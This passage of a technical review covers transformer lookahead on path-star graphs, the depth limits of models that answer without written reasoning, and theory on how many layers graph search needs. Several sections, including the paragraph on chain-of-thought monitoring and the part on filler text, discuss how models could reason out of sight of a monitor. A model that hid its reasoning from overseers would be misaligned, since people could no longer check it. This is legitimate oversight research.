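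Hu and colleagues use two encoders, one to read the beginning of a sequence and one to read the end. A shared output stage predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If the beginning stops at the centre and the end contains only the goal, the token before the end is the goal's neighbour, which takes one lookup to find. Each node added to the end moves this target one node closer to the centre, so the training data contain a series of small steps from the goal back to the first node. Because the output stage has access to the edges only through the first encoder, that encoder has to represent the rest of the path by the time it reaches the centre.

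At test time the second encoder receives an empty sequence, and the network writes the path from the centre outward. The network solved all three graph types that Hu and colleagues tried: two paths of length 5, five of length 5 and two of length 20. Ordinary next-token training did no better than guessing on any of them. Predicting all the nodes at once worked on the smallest graph but failed on the other two. Removing either the second encoder or the backward prediction also reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

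Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, get a similar effect without a second encoder. During training, a small additional network takes the transformer's internal state at one position and the next token, and predicts the transformer's state at the next position. That next state contains information about what follows it, so the training leads states nearer the centre to carry information about distant nodes. Teoh and colleagues kept the original 200,000 graphs and 100 labels, and their networks solved close to 100 percent of graphs with two paths of length 10, five of length 5 or seven of length 7. The two-encoder method solved the first two types but began to fail on the third. Hu and colleagues used 8 million graphs and 50 labels, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

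*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) proposes token-order prediction, which requires less than an exact forecast. It adds a second output layer that ranks all tokens by how soon they will next appear. At the centre of a path-star graph, the correct ranking begins with the nodes on the path, in order from the first to the goal, so the network receives feedback about the far end of the path while it is still at the centre. The researchers remove the extra layer before testing.

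They compared this objective with next-token training and with two forms of multi-token prediction, in which extra parts of the network predict tokens further ahead. Each network trained on 300,000 graphs with 30 possible labels.

| Training objective | 3 paths, length 3 | 3 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 3 | 5 paths, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
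| Two tokens, in parallel | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Four tokens, in parallel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Two tokens, in sequence | 100% | 32.5% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Four tokens, in sequence | 100% | 33.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Token order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token-order prediction was the only method in this comparison to solve graphs with five paths of length 5. The objectives of Hu and colleagues and of Teoh and colleagues also solved graphs of that size in those groups' own experiments.

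The sequential form of multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek uses, did worse than the parallel form on graphs with three paths of length 5. A likely reason is that each later predictor receives the correct tokens in between, which makes copying possible again.

The table also contains two kinds of failure, neither of which measures how far ahead the network can look. A score near 20 percent on graphs with five paths means that the network writes valid paths but chooses among them at random. A score of 0.1 percent means that it rarely writes a valid path, so it has not even learned to follow edges.

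### Changing the examples instead of the objective

Frydenlund kept ordinary next-token training for most experiments and changed the network's inputs. Without these changes, small eight-layer transformers failed on graphs of only nine nodes, even after training on 100 million freshly generated examples, so more data alone was not enough.

Several unrelated changes made small graphs solvable:

- **Hiding earlier nodes.** Frydenlund masked some of the correct earlier nodes or replaced them with random ones.
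- **Nearer targets.** The question sometimes named a node partway along the path as the target, in place of the goal.
- **Mixed lengths.** Training included paths of different lengths.
- **Branching graphs.** Networks trained on trees with side branches and took the test on path-star graphs.
- **Ordered edges.** The edges of each path appeared in order from the centre outward, although edges of other paths could come between them.

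Frydenlund explains most of these results by task decomposition, meaning that the training examples include easier versions of the full problem. On the path through A, B and C, predicting A takes three lookups back from the goal. If A is hidden, predicting B takes two, and the network can learn part of the method it needs for A. A nearer target or a shorter path has the same effect. Ordering the edges helps in a different way, because information in a standard language model flows only forward through the text. With shuffled edges, the model needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first.

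On this account, the copying shortcut is only part of the cause of the failure, since several of the successful changes leave it available. The original task also lacks an intermediate problem, harder than copying one edge but easier than tracing the whole path.

The experiments with nearer targets also show that a negative result can depend on the setup and the number of training runs. Hu and colleagues had tried the same idea and found that the networks still guessed. When Frydenlund returned to a setup close to the original, with a fixed set of graphs, 100 possible labels and the question placed after the edges, only 3 of 20 training runs succeeded, so a researcher who tried just a few runs could easily conclude that the method never works. It worked much more reliably with fresh graphs, fewer labels and the question placed first.

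In another experiment, Frydenlund had the networks list the first node of every path next to the node at its far end before answering. They learned which nodes were first nodes and which were end nodes, and could put one of the two sets in order, but usually could not match each first node to its end node. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching a known first node to its end requires only following edges, not choosing between paths, so Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a path, not in planning. The result shows that weighing alternatives is not the obstacle, although reconstructing a path still counts as lookahead.

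None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs gained more or longer paths, so Frydenlund advises against using path-star graphs to compare new planning methods. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained only on the text of novels would have similar trouble planning a plot twist, though they did not test this. Frydenlund, however, expects the problem to be much weaker in complex tasks, because such small changes remove it in path-star graphs.

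### The order in which a network answers

Reversing the answer removes the difficulty without any change to teacher forcing. In the "reversed path" column of the first table, GPT-2 large writes the path from the goal back to the centre, and its accuracy is at least 99.6 percent on every graph tested, including the one with two paths of length 20. This accuracy is not evidence of lookahead, because the network can find each node by following a single edge from the node before it.

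Some networks learn this order even though the task doesn't specify it. A discrete diffusion model starts with every token of its answer masked and fills the tokens in over several forward passes, in any order. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* compares such models with transformers that write from left to right. The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the centre. As the graphs grew, the number of training examples needed rose steeply for the left-to-right models and much more slowly for the diffusion models.

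Three variations of the task show that this advantage comes from the order in which the models write the answer. Both kinds of model needed similar amounts of training when they had to write the path in reverse, and also when they received the correct first node in advance. When both had to produce only the first node, the diffusion models lost their advantage, because they could no longer write down the later nodes and work back from them. The researchers conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient shortcut and did not learn to look ahead.

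A puzzle's required depth therefore depends on which part of the answer the solver can fill in first. On a path of length 20, a network that must begin with the first node has to trace 18 edges back from the goal in a single forward pass. A diffusion model can trace the same edges over 18 passes, so each pass needs only one lookup.

The goal is not always the easiest place to start. The researchers also built graphs with a choice of paths at both ends, and on these the diffusion model began with a node in the middle and worked outward. A depth label based on the distance from start to goal would be a poor measure of what any one pass had to compute.

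To measure lookahead, a test should therefore require the network to output only the first node, in a single pass. But Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the training signal is too weak in this format. Researchers can avoid this conflict by training the network on the whole path and testing it only on the first step. The first-node format that Xu and colleagues use does not by itself supply the missing training signal.

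### What a failure at shallow depth can show

The best evidence that next-token training causes these failures comes from experiments that change the training objective but keep the same network. Zuhri and colleagues tested a transformer with 14.2 million parameters on graphs with five paths of length 5. It scored 0.1 percent after next-token training and 100 percent after training that included predicting token order. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that GPT-2 large did no better than guessing on two paths of length 5 after next-token training, but scored 98.8 percent on paths of length 10 when it learned to predict all the nodes at once.

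From a success curve, one would infer that networks with standard training plan fewer than four edges ahead. But the network of Hu and colleagues, whose encoders have six layers each, solves paths with nineteen edges, so it cannot be following one edge per layer. Transformers can in principle avoid that limit by joining parts of a path in parallel.

The diffusion study found that even left-to-right models can learn the task perfectly if they also learn to predict the tokens of the graph description and receive enough examples. Their accuracy jumped once when they learned to follow single edges and again, after a long plateau, when they learned to find the first node. A researcher who stopped training on the plateau would have seen a network that could only guess, and might have mistaken incomplete training for a limit on how far ahead the network could plan.

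The better training methods also fail on some graphs that another method can solve. Predicting all the nodes at once fails on two paths of length 20, which the two-encoder method solves. The two-encoder method begins to fail on seven paths of length 7, which next-latent prediction solves. A success shows that the architecture can look ahead at least that far, but a failure applies only to the combination of network, objective and data that was tested.

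A low score can still accurately describe a particular trained network. If a network guesses the first node on paths of length 5, it is not using lookahead to solve those graphs. But the score does not show whether the network could learn to use lookahead with further training. Treating a measured horizon as an upper limit, for example to argue that a model must write out its longer plans, also requires evidence that a different training method would not extend the horizon.

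## Measured depth limits of language models that answer at once

On path-star graphs, language models that must answer without writing out their reasoning do no better than guessing once the paths reach a length between four and eight edges. Xu and colleagues, who made the most detailed measurements, call this a depth ceiling and find it only slightly higher in larger models. Much of their evidence concerns what models learn when training shows only the final answer. Some of the same models can trace longer paths than those they could learn from directly.

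### The models and the scoring rule

Each test graph has k paths of m edges, and the model must name only the first node on the way to the goal. The shortest paths have three edges. For each depth, k is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10.

The researchers train a separate copy of each model for every combination of k and m, and test it on new graphs of the same shape. They don't mix depths in training because easier graphs could help a model learn the method for harder ones.

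The researchers train the smallest model, an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, from scratch. They also fine-tune four of Alibaba's open Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 is not open to public fine-tuning, so they prompt it, either with instructions alone (zero-shot) or with three solved examples of the same k and m (few-shot).

Skill rescales accuracy so that guessing among the k first nodes scores 0:

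skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Accuracy equals 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × skill. On ten paths of six edges, GPT-5.4 had a few-shot skill of 0.36, so its accuracy was 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 42 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

A depth counts as reached if skill is significantly above 0 for at least one of the five values of k. "Significantly" means that a model guessing at random would do at least as well no more than once in 100,000 tests (α = 10⁻⁵).

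| Model | Training graphs per setting | Test graphs per setting | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 2,048 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 2,048 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 2,048 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | None | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, few-shot | None | 100 | 7 |

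The trained models fail abruptly. Qwen 2.5-32B has a skill of at least 0.98 on four-edge paths for every k, but within 0.01 of zero on five-edge paths. GPT-5.4 declines more gradually, with an average few-shot skill of 0.99 at four edges, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six.

The depth in the last column can be well beyond the depth at which a model is dependable, because any reliable sign of success counts under the rule. GPT-5.4 reaches seven edges by this rule, but it is nearly always right only up to four.

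### How the number of test puzzles affects the limit

A test with few puzzles can detect only large departures from guessing. With 2,048 puzzles and ten paths, a skill of 0.04 counts as better than guessing. With 100 puzzles, the number that GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 answered in each setting, the threshold under the same rule is 0.178. Xu and colleagues kept these tests small because of the cost.

This matters for GPT-5.4's zero-shot limit of five. On six-edge paths its skill was between 0.10 and 0.23, which the researchers count as a failure. The table shows how many correct answers those skill values correspond to and how many the rule requires.

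| Number of paths | Expected from guessing | Required by the rule | GPT-5.4, zero-shot, six edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 72 | 55 |
| 3 | 33 | 55 | 47 |
| 4 | 25 | 46 | 42 |
| 5 | 20 | 39 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 26 | 25 |

GPT-5.4 missed the threshold by one answer with both five and ten paths. It solved 207 of the 500 puzzles, while guessing would solve about 138. The chance of guessing that well is below one in a billion. GPT-5.4's zero-shot depth limit is therefore at least six, and if its accuracy held over 2,048 puzzles, it would pass easily with three or more paths.

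At seven edges the same sum gives 167 correct answers. A guesser would do that well roughly once in 600 tests, so the result may reflect a weak ability that a larger test would confirm. At eight edges the total is 134, slightly below what guessing would give.

The few-shot limit of seven has the same weakness. With two paths, GPT-5.4 would usually miss the required 72 correct answers at eight edges even if its true accuracy there were 65 percent. The measurements are good evidence that its performance gets much worse with depth, but they don't show exactly where its foresight ends.

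Prompted models can also fail for reasons unrelated to depth. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, star graphs with 25 paths and asked for the whole path. The model solved none of the 50 puzzles in 16 attempts at each. Choosing the first node at random and following its path would have solved about half of the puzzles at least once. The paper attributes the result to the model strongly favouring a wrong path. A score below chance is evidence of such a bias and gives little information about how far ahead the model could look.

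### Larger networks and uneven results

Xu and colleagues tried to raise the small transformer's limit by enlarging it, one feature at a time. They increased its layers from 8 to 16 and 32, its attention heads (the parts that let each position use information from others) from one to two, four and eight, and its width from 128 to 256 and 512. None of the larger versions learned four-edge paths, and some did worse than the original on three-edge paths. With eight heads, skill fell from 1.00 to 0.75 on graphs with three paths and to about zero on graphs with five.

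The training records suggest that size didn't help because extra layers give a network more room to carry out a method but don't necessarily make the method easier to find. Each network first learns to name any neighbour of the centre, which raises its accuracy to 1/k. If it then finds the method for choosing among the neighbours, accuracy jumps to almost 100 percent. Otherwise it begins to memorize the training graphs, and its accuracy on new ones stays at 1/k.

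The results for larger models are also surprisingly uneven:

| Model and path length | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B, four edges | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3-32B, five edges | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o, five edges | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, six edges | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

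Tracing back from the goal takes the same number of steps however many paths there are. Qwen 3-32B solved graphs with five paths of five edges, so it can carry out a method of that depth in one forward pass. Yet the copy trained on graphs with only two such paths learned only to name a neighbour. GPT-4o failed with four paths but succeeded with three and five. A fixed limit on how far ahead a model can plan would not produce this pattern, but training that only sometimes produces the method could.

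*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) trained diffusion models on these graphs with five paths. Some runs solved the task and others stagnated, depending on the network's random starting values. Frydenlund's experiments with nearer targets also suggest that training outcomes depend on chance. Repeating the failed training runs of Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o with new random seeds would help show whether their limits are stable.

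Differences in the amount of training data complicate the comparison between small and large models. The small transformer was trained on 100,000 graphs per setting and GPT-4o on 100, the number OpenAI recommends. The claim that scale hardly helps therefore rests partly on large models that had much less training on the task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise GPT-4o's limit. They doubt it would help much, because the models fail so suddenly and because more data did not stop the open models from failing. But we would also expect sudden failure from a model that has not yet found the method. Even on the graphs the small transformer eventually solved, its accuracy first rose only to the level of guessing and then jumped.

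### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues explain their results by separating discovery from execution. Discovery is finding a method for tracing paths when the only feedback is whether the first node was right, and execution is running that method within a forward pass. A model can fail at a given depth for either reason, and its score at that depth alone is not enough to tell which.

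The simplest way to separate the two is to train a model on shorter paths and then test it on longer ones. For each model, the researchers took the copy that had mastered the hardest setting and tested it on paths of three to ten edges. Copies of Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o trained only on five-edge paths scored above chance on six-edge paths, although neither model learned anything when trained directly on six-edge paths. Their failure in direct training was therefore a failure of discovery.

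The paper gives two different figures for how far this extends. Its abstract gives a maximum of eight steps. The results section reports that Qwen 3-32B stayed above chance for three edges beyond its training depth and GPT-4o for four. Both had trained at five edges, so their limits would be eight and nine respectively. At these depths, again, the models show some detectable success but have not mastered the task.

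Qwen 2.5-7B, which had trained on three-edge paths, didn't score above chance even on four-edge paths, but 95 percent of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct path. If the path runs from the centre through A, B and C to the goal, the right answer is A, and an answer of B or C is an on-path error. A model that makes many such errors can score well below chance. Models that had never learned a method chose a wrong neighbour of the centre instead.

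Xu and colleagues take on-path errors as a sign that the model found the right path but could not complete all the steps. This may overstate what the model did, since C is next to the goal and can be found with one lookup. On a three-edge path, the answer is always two edges back from the goal. If Qwen 2.5-7B had learned to step back exactly two edges, it would answer B on every four-edge path, even if it could take a third step. On-path errors show that the model traces part of the path, but not whether it stopped because of a limit on execution or a habit from training.

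The larger models made proportionally fewer on-path errors. The researchers suggest that these models learn several methods at once, while smaller ones rely on just one.

### Training with written steps

Written reasoning removes the difficulty almost entirely. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the nodes from the goal back to the first node before stopping. All four Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates. Their average skill was at least 0.99 on paths of twenty edges, four times the greatest depth any of them had learned to handle without writing out the steps.

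This result rules out some simple explanations for the failures when the model answers at once, such as an inability to read the edge list. Like Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed paths, it doesn't measure lookahead. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the model receives feedback on every step during training and can use its own written steps during the test.

Implicit chain of thought, a training technique, keeps the first advantage and removes the second. The small transformer first wrote the whole backward trace. The researchers then deleted nodes one at a time from the start of the trace until only the answer was left, so the transformer had to carry out the missing steps internally.

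On graphs with two paths, this training raised the small transformer's search depth from three edges to six, with a skill of 1.00. The same architecture had failed at four edges when it learned from final answers alone. Its original limit was therefore on what it could discover from those answers, at least for two-path graphs.

The technique did not work on larger graphs. With three or more paths, the network never got beyond three edges. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of such a small model. But some of these scores look more like a breakdown in training than a limit on foresight. On two paths of seven edges, the skill was −1.00, which means the network gave no correct answers, while a coin toss would have got half right.

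Theoretical work supports the distinction between discovering a search method and executing it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that in transformers that carry out depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, each layer beyond the second can double the distance the network checks before a move. The paper's proof that training finds a search method covers only a two-layer network with a fixed first layer and a specially designed sequence of training examples.

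*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a measure of how much work an architecture can do silently. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Going from 8 layers to 32 makes this chain roughly four times as long in the small transformer, but the model's measured limit stayed at three edges. Although the number of layers can cap what a network can do silently, training was the tighter limit here.

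The depth ceiling is less reassuring for chain-of-thought monitoring because training might get around it. A model trained on written plans and then rewarded for shorter and shorter reasoning might learn to use a strategy internally that it could not have discovered without writing out the steps. The implicit chain-of-thought experiment is a small example of this, although its failure on graphs with more paths suggests that the process is not easy.

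### Prompt layout and filler text

A question's layout can also change how much a model computes before it answers. Xu and colleagues' prompts list the edges before the centre and the goal, so the model processes every edge before the prompt gives the node it will have to trace back from.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used a task similar to path-tracing. The prompt contains lookup tables, and the model must find an entry in one table, use the result to find an entry in the next, and so on. The task requires only exact matching and no outside knowledge. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered every problem correctly with two and three lookups and more than 75 percent correctly with four.

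A solver that traces a five-edge path back from the goal also needs four lookups to reach the first node. GPT-5.4's average few-shot skill on those graphs was 0.82, so the two results roughly agree, although Greenblatt's chains have no competing paths. Repeating the graph after the question in the path-star test would be easy and might raise the measured limits without any change to the models.

Even meaningless text before an answer can make a model more accurate. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models arithmetic problems and placed the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Many leading models became more accurate. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus improved the most, while GLM-5 did not improve significantly. On four-digit multiplication, GPT-5.5's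 accuracy rose from 98.5 percent without the numbers to 100 percent with them.

A test of silent planning should therefore control the text before the answer, even when that text contains no reasoning. In the path-star test, GPT-5.4 had to begin its reply with a short fixed tag, which gave it a few extra positions before the answer. So little text probably has only a small effect, but nobody has measured that effect on these graphs.

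### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published path-star results for a model newer than GPT-5.4. Tests on other tasks suggest that the limits measured for GPT-5.4 may be out of date.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (December 2025) gave models easy mathematics problems to solve without written reasoning, and estimated how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American high-school competition. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take such a person 3.5 minutes. The human times are estimates by Opus 4.5, and they can't be converted into a number of steps.

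In a post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani wrote that early indications put the same measure at about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the problems in training, so wrote 24 new prompts, mostly questions that require a chain of facts. Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each prompt at least 20 times, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

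One set of questions gives a small curve of success against question length. The shortest version asks which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to work out first.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
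|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 70 and 62 percent is too small to mean much with 50 attempts at each question, but the overall decline is large. Subramani roughly estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage chains of four or five steps and Sol two or three. Subramani warns that the step counts in the post's charts may be off by one.

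These steps differ from edges in a path-star graph because a model can fail by not recalling a fact, or succeed by associating a description directly with its answer. Sol's weak results therefore don't mean that it looks fewer steps ahead than GPT-5.4, and Astra's four or five steps could correspond to a greater depth on a graph that supplies all the facts.

The cause of Astra's improvement is also uncertain. Astra reportedly passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once. Subramani is not satisfied with OpenAI's explanation that Astra is simply more intelligent, and suspects that the looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, points out that reused layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would gain the same benefit.

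A path-star test of Astra would help because the graph contains every fact the model needs. If Astra did much better than GPT-5.4 on long paths, better recall of facts could not fully explain its progress. With 2,048 puzzles per setting instead of 100, the test could also distinguish a weak ability from guessing.

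## How a network can answer a deep puzzle in few steps

A network can solve a puzzle of depth d in far fewer than d sequential steps. If it joins partial paths in parallel, doubling the depth adds only one step. If it memorized the puzzle's graph in training, a single comparison can be enough. The number of layers in a network is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead it plans.

### The doubling method

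The path S–A–B–C–D–E–F–G–T has eight edges. A solver that follows it one edge at a time starts with the edge from S to A, then adds the other seven in order to reach T. Each addition depends on the previous one, so the solver needs seven successive steps.

In the doubling method, the solver keeps a record of what each vertex can reach and updates all the records at once. At first, each record contains only the next vertex, so S's record contains A, and B's record contains C. In each step, the solver finds the farthest vertex in each record and adds the contents of that vertex's record. In the first step, S's record gains B from A's record, while B's record gains D from C's record. In the second step, S's record gains C and D from B's record. In the third step, it gains every vertex from E through T, all of which are now in D's record.

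| | Farthest vertex in S's record | In B's record | In D's record | Edges covered from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | A | C | E | 1 |
| After one step | B | D | F | 2 |
| After two steps | D | F | T | 4 |
| After three steps | T | T | T | 8 |

The solver does more total work, joining stretches 17 times instead of seven, but it needs only three successive steps. A path of 1,000 edges would take ten steps. The solver then chooses a first move by checking which neighbour of the start has the goal in its record.

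Transformers are well suited to this method. Attention in each layer lets all positions in the text simultaneously copy information from other positions, so one layer can carry out one doubling step.

### Six-layer networks that learned to search

Small transformers can learn something close to this method. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs each, with up to 41 nodes per graph, to name the next node on the way to a goal. The networks differed only in their training graphs:

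- **Random graphs.** Few of these require much lookahead. The network did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, although its training had included a few graphs that deep.
- **Star graphs.** The number and length of the paths varied. The network did reasonably well on the balanced graphs described next, but less well on random ones.
- **Balanced graphs.** Every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common, and the construction removed giveaways. The network was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

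Another network, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12, could also solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no deeper ones. The number of layers doesn't explain this limit, since this network and the one that handled lookaheads up to 20 both had six layers.

These networks did far better than the eight-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues, which never got past three edges. This may be because Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times as many graphs and mixed shallow puzzles with deep ones, which also helped in Frydenlund's experiments. Another possible reason is that their main networks had no causal mask, so each position could read the whole edge list, including later parts.

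Even with these advantages, larger graphs were harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task shrank to nearly zero. They then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network. Larger networks learned to guess well sooner, but they didn't need consistently less training to find the full solution. Networks with a causal mask and a more modern way of encoding positions had the same difficulty.

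Larger graphs still took more training even when the networks learned to write out a depth-first search, including its dead ends, though three layers were enough at every size tested. The backward traces of Xu and colleagues were much easier to learn, probably because a solver that works back from the goal of a path-star graph never meets a dead end.

### How strong the evidence for doubling is

To find out how the networks solved the puzzles, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the flow of information for one input at a time:

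1. They ran the network normally and recorded its answer.
2. They changed each attention weight in the last layer, first to zero and then to a large value. If the score of the answer dropped enough, they marked that copying operation as important.
3. They did the same in earlier layers, and also marked operations that changed the important ones in the last layer.
4. For each important operation, they replaced a node's name with an unused one, or blanked out a position, to see which parts of the input the operation depended on.
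5. They linked the operations into chains from the input to the answer.

The analysis covered 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead, and counted an input as explained if every node on the correct path had an unbroken chain of merges leading to the answer. It found such chains for almost all inputs in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

This is good evidence that the networks merge paths, because it comes from interventions as well as from reading their internal states, but it is weaker evidence that they do nothing else. The researchers had the method in mind before they looked for it, and they discarded operations that fitted neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or goal. They acknowledge that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics. The untrained network is also an easy control, since it has no working method. A more demanding test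 would be to rewrite a stored record and check that the network's answer changes to match, as Taufeeque and colleagues require before they say that a network uses a plan.

The networks also don't consistently double the length of a stretch at each layer, because many merges joined stretches shorter than the longest available. Saparov and colleagues point out that six layers were more than the training puzzles needed, so nothing in training rewarded the longest possible merges. They think this is why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on much deeper puzzles.

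### How many layers are enough

Theorems about transformers show that the saving in steps is general. Most concern graph connectivity, or whether a path joins two nodes. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the greatest distance between connected nodes.

They also prove that slower growth is not enough for a network of moderate width if a well-known conjecture holds. According to the conjecture, many computers working in parallel, each with limited memory, need a number of rounds of communication proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends this result to networks that receive blank tokens as extra room for computation. Under the same conjecture,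 these networks still need logarithmic depth unless the number of blank tokens grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity in any graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for any graph of up to about 2.1 billion. These figures correspond to a fixed 18 layers plus two more for each doubling of the number of nodes.

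Sanford and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler task, in which the network makes k lookups in a string of letters. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one lookup gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two lookups give c. A transformer can make k such lookups with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down.

An even faster method is possible if the network receives the graph as a table of which nodes are neighbours. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study a simplified transformer in which each layer joins three stretches instead of two. With L layers (L here is not the lookahead), it can decide connectivity in every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart. This limit is exact when the network's weights are non-negative,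 because any such network fails on some graph with connected nodes 3^L + 1 edges apart.

The theorem closest to the puzzle test comes from *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, which appeared in November 2026 with computer-checked proofs. It shows that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

edges before it chooses its next node. The first layer organizes the edge list, and the second records each node's neighbours, which gives a reach of one edge. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that reach. The last layer checks which neighbours of the current node have the target in their records. The extra 1 in the formula is the step to that neighbour.

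With six layers, the reach doubles three times, from 1 to 8, so the lookahead is 9. With ten layers, it doubles seven times, to 128, so the lookahead is 129. The check shows only whether the target is within range, so the network may choose a neighbour on a longer route than necessary.

The three formulas give very different numbers for the same number of layers:

| Source | What the network has to do | Reach with 6 layers | Reach with 10 layers |
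|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* | Find a neighbour that leads to the target | 9 | 129 |
| Sanford and colleagues | Make a series of lookups in a string | 31 | 511 |
| Ye and colleagues | Decide whether two nodes are connected | 729 | 59,049 |

Both the tasks and the networks differ. For example, the network that Ye and colleagues study starts with an organized table of neighbours, and its internal state doubles in width at every layer. Only their formula comes with a matching exact limit. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer transformers handled lookaheads of up to 20, so 9 is not the maximum for such networks.

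### A model with a linear limit

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) gives a much less optimistic estimate of the depth a network can handle. In its model, a single forward pass can handle a search tree whose depth is at most a constant times the number of layers. If the constant were 1, a 12-layer network could handle a depth of 12, whereas the November theorem gives a lookahead of 513 for the same number of layers.

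The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. The November theorem is about whether a node can be reached, while Zhang and colleagues study backtracking, in which the solver must return to the most recent unfinished branch, then to the one before it, and so on. Backtracking resembles matching nested brackets, and earlier work showed that transformers cannot match brackets with unlimited nesting unless the number of layers or attention heads grows with the input. That result is a reason to expect some growth for backtracking, but the linear rate is an assumption.

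Their experiments don't settle the rate either. The researchers trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had them write out their searches. All 54 scored below the ceiling that the model predicts, but the researchers had fitted the ceiling to those same scores. The best scores with 12, 24 and 48 layers were within one percentage point of each other, so the results provide little evidence of how the limit grows beyond 12 layers. They do support the narrower claim that width is no substitute for depth here, because doubling the width of 12-layer and 24-layer networks changed the best score by less than one percentage point.

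### What a network can represent and what training finds

A theorem that a network can carry out a method shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 32 layers for any graph of up to 128 nodes, yet Xu and colleagues' 32-layer transformer failed on path-star graphs with at most 41 nodes.

Training sometimes gets close to what theory allows. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on the lookup task, mixing all values of k from 0 to 16. Networks with four, five and six layers did well up to k = 4, 8 and 16, so each extra layer doubled the number of lookups a network could handle. The formula allows 7, 15 and 31. The networks' attention patterns also matched the intermediate results that the proof uses. The mixture of easy and hard examples probably helped, as it did for Saparov and colleagues.

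Training a network on puzzles that are too deep can harm it. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it almost never got the whole graph right when the graph was made of two separate chains of ten nodes, even though the greatest distance in these chains is nine edges, which two layers can handle in theory.

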